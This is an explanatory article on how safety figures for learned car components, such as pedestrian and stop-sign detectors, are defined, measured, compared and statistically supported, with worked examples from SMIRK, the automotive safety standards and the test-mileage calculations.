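# How safety claims for machine learning in cars are measured, compared and reported

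## What does a safety figure for a learned car component claim?

Cars increasingly rely on learned components, which are pieces of software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer. A learned component may be a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images, a planner that chooses the car's path, or a single model that turns camera images directly into a trajectory. Carmakers, suppliers and operators of driverless fleets support their safety claims for these components with figures such as a miss rate, the share of difficult situations that tests have covered, or a crash rate below that of human drivers. To interpret any such figure, a reader needs to know what was counted, out of what total, and what it was compared with.

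### A detector that brakes the car

A camera-based pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking is one of the simpler learned components in a car. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source braking system of this kind that has unusually full public documentation and runs only in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead and computes the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around any pedestrian it detects. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a few hand-written rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If a detection passes these checks with enough confidence, the car brakes at full power.

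The system can fail in two ways. It can miss a pedestrian, which the team rated as very severe, although the driver can still brake. Or it can brake for something that isn't there, which the team rated as somewhat less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

In conventional software, a reviewer can find the lines that decide when to brake and check them against a specification. This works for the hand-written code around SMIRK's network, but not for the network itself. The team used an off-the-shelf design, YOLOv5, without modification, and the same code would detect traffic cones if trained on other pictures. It detects pedestrians because training has adjusted about 7.5 million numbers, and a reviewer cannot read through them and conclude that the car will stop for a child in a dark coat. The reviewer also has less to check them against, because developers of learned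 components typically replace the detailed specification with data sets (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025).

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that no small disturbance to a given image will change the network's output. But Paterson and colleagues report that these methods do not yet scale to the networks in many industrial applications, and that a "small disturbance" in the mathematical sense may have little to do with fog or glare. The case for the detector's safety therefore rests mostly on measurement, in which engineers show it many images or scenarios and count the outcomes.

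### Where it has to work, and how developers argue that it does

Developers build a detector for a limited set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, which they state as its operational design domain (ODD). SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: single-lane rural asphalt roads with clear markings, a top speed of 70 km/h, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. A figure measured in these conditions does not show how well SMIRK works at night, in rain, or when two people cross together.

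A safety figure serves as evidence in a safety case. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, divide a safety case into a claim that the system is acceptably safe, an argument for that claim, evidence for the argument, and the context in which all of it holds. Even for SMIRK's empty country road, the safety case comprises 34 artefacts, including requirements, data sets, test logs and arguments. Loba and colleagues add that the self-driving company Aurora has published the structure of its argument without the underlying evidence, and that manufacturers' safety reports often leave the argument implicit. Outsiders therefore often see a figure without the argument it supports.

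The figures come from verification and validation. In verification, developers check whether the component meets its specification. In validation, they check whether it is safe enough in use, which includes looking for dangerous situations the specification doesn't cover. A component can pass verification but fail validation. For example, SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so a detector that misses a person who has fallen in the road could still meet all of them.

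Machine-learning engineers also use the word "validation" in a different sense. To them, validation data is a portion of the development data that they hold back from training and use to tune the model. SMIRK's developers used 27,843 such images to choose how confident the network must be before its output counts as a pedestrian. This step is part of building the detector and does not test whether the finished product is safe enough.

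### What the standards ask for

Five documents come up often in this field. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), deals with malfunctions. Developers identify the hazards a fault could cause, set safety goals, and control the hardware failures and design errors that could violate those goals. They grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*). The standard assumes that the function is safe as long as it works as designed, but a detector that overlooks a pedestrian against low sun may have no fault in this sense.

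*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) fills that gap. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functions that are not good enough for the situation, and it singles out machine learning as a relevant case. Developers must look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and set acceptance criteria for the risk that remains. The introduction gives tests with a high coverage of relevant scenarios as an example of what to do, but it doesn't specify a number for "high".

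*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It states that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Instead, it calls for an assurance argument specific to each project.

UL 4600, an American standard, likewise requires a safety argument. Its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories (2020), said at the launch that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. The standard applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it does not cover a driver-assistance brake like SMIRK.

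Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), guidance from the University of York, takes developers through six stages, from scoping to deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. Developers derive the thresholds themselves.

On these accounts, none of the five sets a maximum miss rate for a learned component or gives a formula for test coverage. This is defensible, because a miss that is harmless in one vehicle can kill someone in another. Paterson and colleagues also note that a single value is rarely an adequate safety threshold, because fewer misses usually mean more false alarms. But without a common threshold or formula, two suppliers can follow the same standard and publish figures that nobody can compare.

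In practice, developers supply the numbers. Paterson and colleagues show how they might do this for a stop-sign detector. The developers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then estimate how many signs the car will meet in that distance, which gives a tolerable chance of missing any one of them, and allow for the camera seeing each sign in many frames. The worked example ends with a requirement to detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. For its main target, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, SMIRK's team reused a threshold from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in simulation that it suited their system. This is reasonable for a demonstrator, but it also shows how an illustrative number can become a requirement when no standard specifies one.

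### The parts of a safety figure

Another of SMIRK's requirements is that the detector miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. To use a figure like this, a reader needs to know the event counted, the denominator, the rule for choosing the cases, the baseline, the uncertainty, the software version, and the claim the figure should support.

In SMIRK's tests, a miss is an image that contains a pedestrian but in which the network draws no box. If the network draws a box in the wrong place, the testers record a false positive, and the miss rate does not change. A box counts as correct when its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Borg and colleagues show two boxes that fail this rule although each is on a real pedestrian, and they note that braking would have been right in both cases if the pedestrian had been on a collision course. A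 false positive in the test is therefore a different event from ghost braking on the road.

The choice of denominator can change a safety figure by orders of magnitude. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm give example requirements for a component that judges whether the car is on a road where hands-off driving is permitted. It must classify at least 99% of cases correctly and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also produce a score at least five times a second, and at that rate it produces 180,000 scores in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, the 99% requirement allows 1,800 errors in ten hours, while the other requirement allows one. In pedestrian detection, the usual denominator for false positives is unavailable, because nobody can count all the places in an image where a pedestrian might have been but was not. SMIRK's team divides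 by the number of images instead and allows one false positive per thousand images.

What a safety figure means also depends on how the test cases were chosen. SMIRK's developers generated 4,928 pedestrian scenarios from regular grids of values such as speed, angle and distance, so among pedestrians who cross the road, one who starts 10 metres ahead of the car appears as often as one who starts 90 metres ahead. Paterson and colleagues recommend that testers over-represent difficult cases. Both are sensible ways to look for weaknesses, but neither gives an error rate that estimates how often errors would occur on real roads. Averages over the whole test set can also hide poor results under particular conditions, so SMIRK's testers break their results down by slice, which is a subset of the test data that shares a condition, such as children, running pedestrians or people far from the car.

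Whether a 7% miss rate is good depends on the baseline, which could be chance, an earlier version, a rival product or a human driver. For a brake that only assists the driver, the natural comparison is between the same driver with and without that assistance, and a miss rate on images does not provide it.

The uncertainty in a detection rate depends largely on the number of test cases. A detector that finds 95 of 100 pedestrians and one that finds 9,500 of 10,000 both score 95%. If the cases are independent, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 89% to 98% for the first detector and from 94.6% to 95.4% for the second. Successive frames of one video are far from independent, so a test with many frames may contain few independent cases.

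A safety figure also applies to only one version of the software. Retraining changes the model's 7.5 million parameters. Even without retraining, raising the confidence threshold (0.448 in SMIRK) normally reduces ghost detections but increases misses, so the old miss rate no longer applies. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to be approved again before it goes back into use.

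A safety figure also has to support a particular claim. The claim that a car is acceptably safe around pedestrians is far larger than the claim that a network met its requirement on a given set of simulated images. Paterson and colleagues insist that a safety claim, unlike a performance claim, makes sense only for a given system in a given environment. Borg and colleagues maintain this distinction by presenting a complete safety case for SMIRK's learned component while stressing that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

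### Three invented claims

Suppose that an imaginary supplier sells a pedestrian detector of this type for real cars, and that its brochure carries three figures. All three are invented, though their form is ordinary enough:

- "95% edge-case coverage"
- "90% agreement with expert explanations"
- "98% validation coverage"

The first figure has no clear denominator. An edge case is a rare or difficult situation in which the component may fail, and the brochure does not specify whether the 95% refers to a list the supplier drew up or to all the edge cases that exist. It also does not define "covered", which might mean that the supplier ran a test or that the detector passed it. The brochure gives no ODD, and one as narrow as SMIRK's would exclude most of what drivers would call edge cases before testing starts. It also omits how the supplier found the cases, whether another method would have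 found more, how uncertain the 95% is and which version was tested.

For the second claim, suppose the product also gives a reason each time it brakes, and the supplier has compared these reasons with ones written by experts. A reader cannot tell what counted as agreement (the same words, the same object or the same part of the image) or whether the 90% is a share of frames, braking events or individual judgements. The most serious omission is the baseline, because if every case in the sample involved a pedestrian in front of the car, a program that always printed "pedestrian ahead" might score very well. It would also help to know how many experts there were and how often they agreed with each other. Finally, the supplier does not say whether the figure is meant to show that the reasons sound right to people or that they are why the car braked.

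The supplier does not specify whether the third figure, 98%, is coverage of requirements, conditions or scenarios, or which of the two meanings of "validation" applies. SMIRK's tests show how much coverage depends on what is counted. Six features of a pedestrian scenario, such as distance, walking speed and crossing angle, give 2,430 possible combinations of values. Borg and colleagues picked 25 scenarios and report that these cover every pairing of two values. They cannot cover every pairing, because six pedestrian appearances and five crossing angles alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario holds only one of them. Even if the reported 100% coverage of pairs were correct, the 25 scenarios would cover only about 1% of the combinations. The supplier's 98% could come from either sort of count. Readers also cannot tell from it how many of the tests the detector failed, or what is in the other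 2%.

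## What does a component's error rate say about danger on the road?

The invented brochure leaves out the most common figure for a detector, its miss rate. To compute one, testers compare the boxes the detector draws with the ground truth, a set of boxes marking where the objects really are. A true positive (TP) is a real object that the detector found. A false positive (FP) is a detection that matches no real object, and a false negative (FN) is a real object that the detector missed. Three ratios follow:

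- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of detections that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector finds
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 − recall

In SMIRK's final test, the network detected a pedestrian within 50 metres in 86,847 images, missed the pedestrian in another 165, and produced 178 false positives. Its precision and recall were both 99.8%, and its miss rate was 0.19%.

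Borg and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.18%, because they divide by all 92,592 images in that range, including those with no pedestrian to miss. The difference is trivial here, but dividing by all images also distorts their main accuracy figure. Within 80 metres, only 96.3% of the images contained a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored 96.3%. The network scored 96.1%, close to that maximum, and its recall was 99.9%. Anyone who compared the 96.1% with another detector's recall of 98% would wrongly rank this network lower.

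### Settings that change the score

Testers have to decide how closely a drawn box must match the true one. SMIRK requires the overlap to be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover, which is a threshold of 0.5 on the usual measure, intersection over union (IoU). Borg and colleagues show two rejected boxes with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.4, both of which would count as correct at a threshold of 0.3.

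By the usual convention, a pedestrian whose box fails the threshold also counts as missed, so recall rises along with precision when fewer boxes fail. SMIRK's written rule counts such a box only as a false positive, but the published counts suggest that these pedestrians were counted as missed too. Hits and misses add up to exactly 202,712, the number of test images with a pedestrian. The total would be lower if pedestrians with badly placed boxes had been left out of both groups.

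The distance range matters more. Over all distances the network missed 2.1% of pedestrians, and within 80 metres it missed 0.14%. Almost all of the difference comes from images of a child more than 80 metres away. The child fills only a few pixels, and the network missed it in 24% of these images. The 80-metre cut-off is reasonable for SMIRK, because at its top speed of 70 km/h the four-second trigger corresponds to 78 metres from a standing pedestrian. At 130 km/h the trigger distance would be 144 metres, and a miss rate "within 80 metres" would leave out much of the range in which the system needs to detect pedestrians.

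Test protocols also often exclude objects that are tiny, mostly hidden or hard to identify, so misses of these objects are not counted. SMIRK's team kept such cases and reported separately on the 1,031 images in which the pedestrian's box touches the edge of the picture. The network missed 165 of these people, or 16%. It also missed 165 people within 50 metres in the whole test, so these are very probably the same images. A rule that excluded half-visible pedestrians as unclear would have removed 0.5% of the test images and brought the close-range miss rate to zero, even though an emergency brake is clearly needed when a person steps into view just ahead of the car.

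Finally, testers can calculate the miss rate by object, frame or encounter, where an encounter is one approach to one pedestrian from first sight to passing. SMIRK's images never show more than one pedestrian, so the rates by object and by frame are the same. But if every frame of a busy street shows ten people and the detector always misses one of them, the miss rate is 10% by object and 100% by frame. The rate by encounter depends on whether the detector keeps missing the same person.

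### From frames to encounters

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the car brakes too late only if the detector misses ten frames in a row. At SMIRK's rate of ten frames a second, ten frames take one second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres.

If a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. With the same miss rate per frame, the chance is 5% if the misses always occur together, so that the detector sees a given pedestrian either in every frame or in none. Between these extremes, the chance depends on how likely one miss is to follow another. It is about 1 in 10,000 if that probability is 50%, and about 1 in 150 if it is 80%.

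Misses tend to cluster because their causes, such as a dark coat, low sun or a parked van, are still there a tenth of a second later. SMIRK's testers also looked at every run of five consecutive frames, which allows a rough check. If misses were independent, a miss rate of 0.14% would produce two or more misses in about 0.002% of these runs. The testers found two or more in 0.13% of them, about 70 times as many.

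A car that fails to detect a pedestrian throughout an encounter does not always hit them. To estimate collisions from the per-frame miss rate, an analyst needs information that the rate does not include: how often pedestrians are on a collision course, how often the driver brakes or the pedestrian steps back, and whether the detections that do occur come early enough for the car to brake in time.

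### SMIRK, from hazard to test result

SMIRK's team began with a workshop on hazards and condensed the result into a single requirement that the system brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This prohibits both missing pedestrians and ghost braking. To meet the requirement, the learned component must recognise pedestrians once the car reaches the four-second trigger and reject objects unlike those in the training data.

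The team then added numbers, mostly adapted from earlier research. The published chain doesn't connect the 7% limit on misses to a tolerable number of people hit. One of the numbers does address clusters of misses, requiring that in 99% of five-frame runs the detector miss a pedestrian no more than once.

Engineers who had not helped train the network ran the final test on three simulated people it had never been shown: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. They tested the network alone, then with the anomaly detector, the second network that rejects objects that look unfamiliar.

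| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m, per image | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m, per image | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives within 80 m, per image | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame runs with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

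The network alone exceeds the limit on false positives, partly because it classified pyramids as people. The anomaly detector rejects the pyramids, but it also rejects 2,762 pedestrians within 50 metres of the car that the network had detected. With the anomaly detector on, 2.3% of five-frame runs contain two or more misses. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass because they test against 3%, but their written requirement allows only 1%.

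These misses are almost as clustered as they could be. The combined system misses 2.0% of pedestrians per frame within 80 metres. If misses at that rate were independent, only 0.4% of runs would contain two or more misses. One of SMIRK's design rules probably explains much of the clustering. Once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it, whatever later frames show.

The testers reported separate results for near and far, walking and running, partly visible, male, female and child pedestrians, which show who was affected. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group, but with the anomaly detector on, the network's miss rate for the child within 50 metres stayed below 1%. Of the 2,762 pedestrians wrongly rejected, 2,546 were the construction worker, the only man in the test. Presumably the anomaly detector rejected him because nobody in the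 training images was dressed like him. The simulator ran the same scenarios for each person, so he should appear in about 29,000 of the close-range images, which puts his miss rate near 9%. That exceeds the 7% limit, although the average of 3.2% meets it.

The team also tested the whole braking system in 25 simulated encounters. It detected the pedestrian in the first possible frame every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two encounters. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the brakes had hardly begun to slow it at impact. In the other, braking cut the speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. Both runs count as passes because the test required only that SMIRK brake. A system can therefore hit people even when its detector misses no one. The detector also found the construction worker in all four tests that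 included him, although it misses him in 9% of close-range images. Neither set of simulated results gives a rate for real roads.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example using the same stop-sign detector as Paterson and colleagues. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) starts from a tolerable number of missed signs and arrives at the same requirement, which is to detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

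The use case omits three intermediate values from that calculation: the number of misses permitted, the number of signs the car will meet, and the number of frames in which it must detect each sign. These values matter because misses can cluster on a few signs. Suppose the car passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles. One detector detects each sign in 95% of frames, while another detects 95 of the signs in every frame and never detects the other five. Both satisfy the requirement, but only the second lets the car drive through five stop signs.

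Hawkins adds a requirement to limit false detections and another to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. He then combines all three requirements into a single target, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. Average precision summarises a detector's precision as testers lower its confidence threshold to find more objects, and mAP is the mean of average precision across object types. Researchers commonly use mAP, but it is an awkward safety requirement because it averages over many confidence thresholds, while a car normally runs at one, and two detectors with the same mAP can miss different numbers of signs. Hawkins acknowledges part of the problem by saying that developers must justify that 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. For position, this means converting the overlap between boxes into metres, but he does not show how to do this.

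Unlike SMIRK, this example uses about 52,000 real photographs from German roads, with the signs that don't occur in Britain removed. Some of the bad weather is artificial. To test for fog, the developers added haze to the images, and the chosen model kept its mAP above 0.9 up to a haze setting of 0.5. The stated aim was to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but the use case reports no human result and doesn't convert the haze setting into metres of visibility. Hawkins presents the example as one pass through a process that developers would repeat many times, and it's best read as a template for the argument.

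### Turning a measured rate into an acceptance criterion

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sets out formally what a measured error rate would have to show. He starts with a contract: whenever the inputs satisfy certain assumptions (say, an upright pedestrian in daylight), the component's output must satisfy a guarantee (say, a correct box). Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so developers set an acceptance criterion, AC, and require that

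P(guarantee holds, given that the assumptions hold) ≥ AC

This probability weights each input by how often it occurs on the road. Testers don't have that probability, so they check whether 1 − λ exceeds AC, where λ is the measured failure rate (the number of failures divided by the number of test inputs). This substitution works only if every input is equally likely, or if the test set has the same mix of conditions as the road.

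A detector's failure rate on a test set can differ greatly from its rate on the road if the two have different mixes of conditions. For example, if a detector fails in 1% of clear-weather images and 20% of foggy ones, λ is 10.5% on a test set that is half fog and 1% on a test set without fog, while the failure rate on roads with fog 2% of the time is about 1.4%. SMIRK's regular grid of scenarios has the same weakness.

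Burton concludes that test inputs should reflect the mix expected on the road, but concedes that nobody can know the true mix for something as complex as driving. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation. A lower target requires a more precise estimate, and getting enough samples soon becomes a problem. He also suggests limits that an average cannot express, such as a maximum number of successive errors or an even spread of errors across types of input. SMIRK's five-frame requirement limits successive errors, while requiring an even spread would have exposed the system's trouble with the construction worker.

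Because direct measurement is too weak alone, Burton combines it with other evidence. Developers run targeted tests for known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to sensor noise or confidence scores that don't match actual accuracy. They also show that measures taken during design, such as better training data, have removed causes of error, and that measures active during driving, such as an anomaly detector, catch errors that remain. Measures active during driving can also do harm, as in SMIRK, where the anomaly detector prevented one hazard but aggravated the other. Burton's framework is conceptual and uses no test data, so it clarifies what a developer has to argue, but he gives no evidence that the resulting arguments predict safety.

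### Estimating performance by situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) accounts for the mix of situations by dividing the ODD into situations, such as "rainy, night", and keeping a separate estimate for each. It then combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs. It records how much evidence supports each estimate using subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that represents doubt as a separate quantity.

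An opinion in subjective logic has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes, s failures and a constant W (here 2),

- belief = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

The estimated success rate is the belief plus the uncertainty multiplied by the base rate. The base rate is the success rate one would assume without any data, here 0.5. As cases accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the base rate has less effect on the estimate.

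Herd and colleagues tested this with a newer relative of SMIRK's detector on the 10,000 real validation images of BDD100K, a public collection of American driving scenes. Over all conditions the detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, an estimated recall of 0.65 with almost no uncertainty. The estimate was also 0.65 for clear days, and 0.58 for rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk the detector found 5 people and missed 17, which gives an estimate of 0.25 with an uncertainty of 0.083. The overall figure is accurate as an average, but it doesn't show the poor result in fog or how little evidence there is for that result. The images included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Plain recall would be 0%, while the method gives 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which indicates that more tests are needed.

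The method assumes that the chance of failure is roughly constant within a situation and that each person is an independent trial. The second assumption is doubtful because several of the 22 people in the fog may come from the same picture. If they do, even an uncertainty of 0.083 is too low. The method also depends on identifying which situation the car is in. When this is uncertain, the method divides each observation between situations, for example 0.8 to one and 0.2 to another.

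Wrong labels are more harmful than uncertain ones. Herd and colleagues simulated mislabelling by moving clear-day results into the rarer situations, and concluded that it mainly blurs the differences between situations and doesn't produce false precision. But their formulas suggest a worse outcome for rare situations. If 10% of the clear-day cases were labelled "fog at dawn or dusk", the estimate for that situation would rise from 0.25 to 0.63 and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.004, so the estimate would look both good and well supported.

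When Herd and colleagues recombine the situations, the overall recall is still 0.65, but the uncertainty is about 21 times as large. The recall is unchanged because the results and the frequencies of the situations both come from the same set of images. For a particular fleet, the frequencies would have to come from where and when its cars drive. The method is intended for data gathered while a component runs in a car without controlling it, but Herd and colleagues have not yet tried it on such data. Their evaluation also counts people in single images, so it cannot show whether the detector would have missed the same person for a whole second.

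## How much testing does a claim of rare failure need?

Safety claims often concern failures so rare that a test may not produce any. A developer who observes no failures still needs to know how high the true failure rate could be.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a braking system fails in a share p of its encounters with pedestrians, and testers run n independent encounters. The chance that the system gets through all of them without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still believable after a clean test, testers look for the p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

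(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn). That makes pn equal to −ln 0.05, which is about 3, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After n encounters without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. A supplier who claims at most one failure in 10,000 encounters therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the test plan allows one failure, the same claim needs about 47,000 encounters. Ten thousand encounters without a failure support only a claim of at most one failure in about 3,300.

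The 95% means that a system worse than the claim would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, not that the system is 95% likely to be good enough. Good systems often fail the test. A system that fails once in 20,000 encounters is twice as good as the claim, but it would get through 30,000 encounters without a failure only 22% of the time. A system ten times as good as the claim would pass 74% of the time.

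### Matching human drivers and beating them

The same formula works for deaths per mile. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-car operator Waymo, gives the American rate for 2024 as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death.

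In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock made this calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. More common events require less driving. Reported crashes occur at a rate of 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough.

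The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if nobody dies during the test. A car as safe as the average driver would be expected to cause about three deaths over that distance, and would have a 5% chance of causing none. Even a car 20% safer would have only a 9% chance of causing none.

To show that such a car really is safer, analysts have to allow for deaths and compare the count with what human drivers would have caused. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

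n = λ_car × (1.645 / (λ_human − λ_car))²

where n is the number of miles, each λ is a death rate per mile, and 1.645 is the value for 95% confidence. For a car that is 20% safer, n is about 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the car about 43. Chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is just large enough to be convincing. Over 275 million miles the expected counts would be 3.0 and 2.4, and chance would swamp the difference.

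Even with 5 billion miles, the test would detect the improvement only half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, Kalra and Paddock calculate 11 billion miles, or 518 years for their fleet. Smaller improvements take far more miles because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. They call even these figures optimistic, because the formula treats the human rate as exactly known. They add that a weaker claim, that the car is at most slightly worse than human drivers, could take fewer miles if the car is actually better.

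### Why video frames aren't independent trials

These calculations assume that each trial is independent of the others. Consider a test set of 100,000 video frames taken from 1,000 clips of 100 frames each. If the frames were independent, a clean result would put the failure rate below 0.003%. But misses cluster within a clip, and survey statisticians correct for this kind of grouping with the design effect:

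- design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ
- effective sample size = N / design effect

N is the total number of frames and m is the number of frames per clip. The within-clip correlation, ρ, is 0 if results in the same clip are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 100,000 frames carry about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.003% to about 0.15%. Longer clips would barely help, because at this correlation 1,000 clips can never carry more information than 2,000 independent frames.

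The formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so it's only a rough guide when no frame fails. A clean test also gives no information about ρ, which has to come from other data. Counting clips is safer. A thousand independent clean clips support the claim that the detector fails somewhere in at most 0.3% of clips.

Clips can also be related, for example when they come from the same drive or show the same person. SMIRK's final test used only three simulated people. For judging how the system performs on new people, the test's sample size is therefore closer to three than to 200,000.

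### How a supplier could shorten the test

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews published methods for supporting claims of rare failure with less driving. Residual risk is the risk that remains after developers have taken their safety measures. The team worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt with funding from the car supplier Continental.

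Their starting point is an example in ISO 21448 about an emergency brake that sometimes brakes for nothing, so that the car behind may run into it. The example requires that this ghost braking happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Analysts take that rate from traffic statistics and calculate the test distance as

distance without ghost braking = −ln(α) / A

where A is the highest acceptable rate and α is the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes. With α at 5%, this is the zero-failure bound again. The example in the standard uses 67% confidence, which shortens the distance from 3/A to 1.1/A but lets a system exactly at the limit pass one time in three. The standard doesn't require any particular confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues write that moving from 67% to 99% multiplies the distance by 4.6, although their formula gives about 4.2.

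If the car brakes for no reason during the test, it fails. The developers cannot keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because every extension gives a bad system another chance to pass. Restarting the test with an unchanged system has the same effect. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test at 95% confidence, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

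Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways to reduce the distance, and they stress that the ratings are their own subjective judgements.

| Approach | Threat to validity | Ready to use? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for ghost braking that harms nobody | low to moderate | yes |
| Split the failure into a trigger and a response | low to moderate | partly to fully |
| Test redundant channels separately | moderate | yes |
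| Accept lower confidence | serious | yes |
| Test sequentially, with a rule for when to stop | moderate | yes |
| Use Bayesian statistics | low to serious | depends on the prior |
| Drive more demanding routes | serious | no |
| Extrapolate from near misses | low to serious | partly |
| Replay existing recordings | moderate | no |
| Test scenarios instead of distance | moderate | partly |

They found no approach that is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and none that could replace road driving altogether.

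Sequential testing lets testers check results as they arrive and continue after a failure instead of starting again, but the reduction in test distance can be small. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, it can require less distance than a zero-failure test only if testers accept at least about a 92% chance of rejecting a system that is good enough.

### Splitting the system into parts

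Only some ghost braking causes a collision. Suppose a car is close behind in one case out of ten, and one in five of those cases ends in a crash. One in 50 ghost brakings then causes a crash, so the acceptable rate of ghost braking is 50 times the acceptable rate of crashes, and the test distance is 50 times shorter. This assumes that both fractions are right for the new car. Betschinske and colleagues add that the calculation usually ignores the uncertainty in such fractions.

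Developers can also divide the failure itself. An emergency brake acts for no reason only if the car first predicts a collision that isn't coming and its decision logic then responds:

rate of ghost braking = rate of false predictions × P(braking, given a false prediction)

Suppose the limit is one ghost braking per million miles. Showing directly that a car meets it would take 3 million miles without a ghost braking. If false predictions occur once per 1,000 miles, the developer can measure their rate quickly, but must also show that at most one in 1,000 of them leads to braking. That takes 3,000 false predictions without a braking, and collecting them at one per 1,000 miles takes 3 million miles again.

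The method reduces test driving only if the false predictions come from a source other than new test drives. Betschinske and colleagues suggest using recordings from earlier vehicles, but developers would have to show that the new car makes the same kinds of false prediction, which the team lists as an open problem. Splitting the claim also lowers the guaranteed confidence. If each part has 95% confidence, the combined claim is guaranteed only 90%.

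Redundancy can reduce the required testing much more. If two independent channels each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. Testers could support that claim with 30,000 encounters without a miss per channel, instead of 300 million for the whole system. But a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner) may both perform poorly in heavy rain. If the second channel misses 1% of the pedestrians that the first one misses, the joint failure rate is one in a million, 100 times higher than if the channels were independent. Testers would need evidence about the two channels together to rule out that 1%.

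### Oversampling hard cases in simulation

Importance sampling uses simulated tests that contain far more difficult situations than real roads do, and then corrects for the excess. Let f(x) be the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(x_i) × f(x_i) / q(x_i)

where I(x_i) is 1 if the system fails in simulated case i and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio f/q reduces the weight of each failure according to how much the simulation over-represents that situation.

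Suppose a system can fail only when a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked van, which happens in one real encounter in 10,000 but in half of the simulated ones. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the system fails 100 times in 10,000 simulated encounters, the estimated failure rate is two per million. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million encounters to produce 100 failures.

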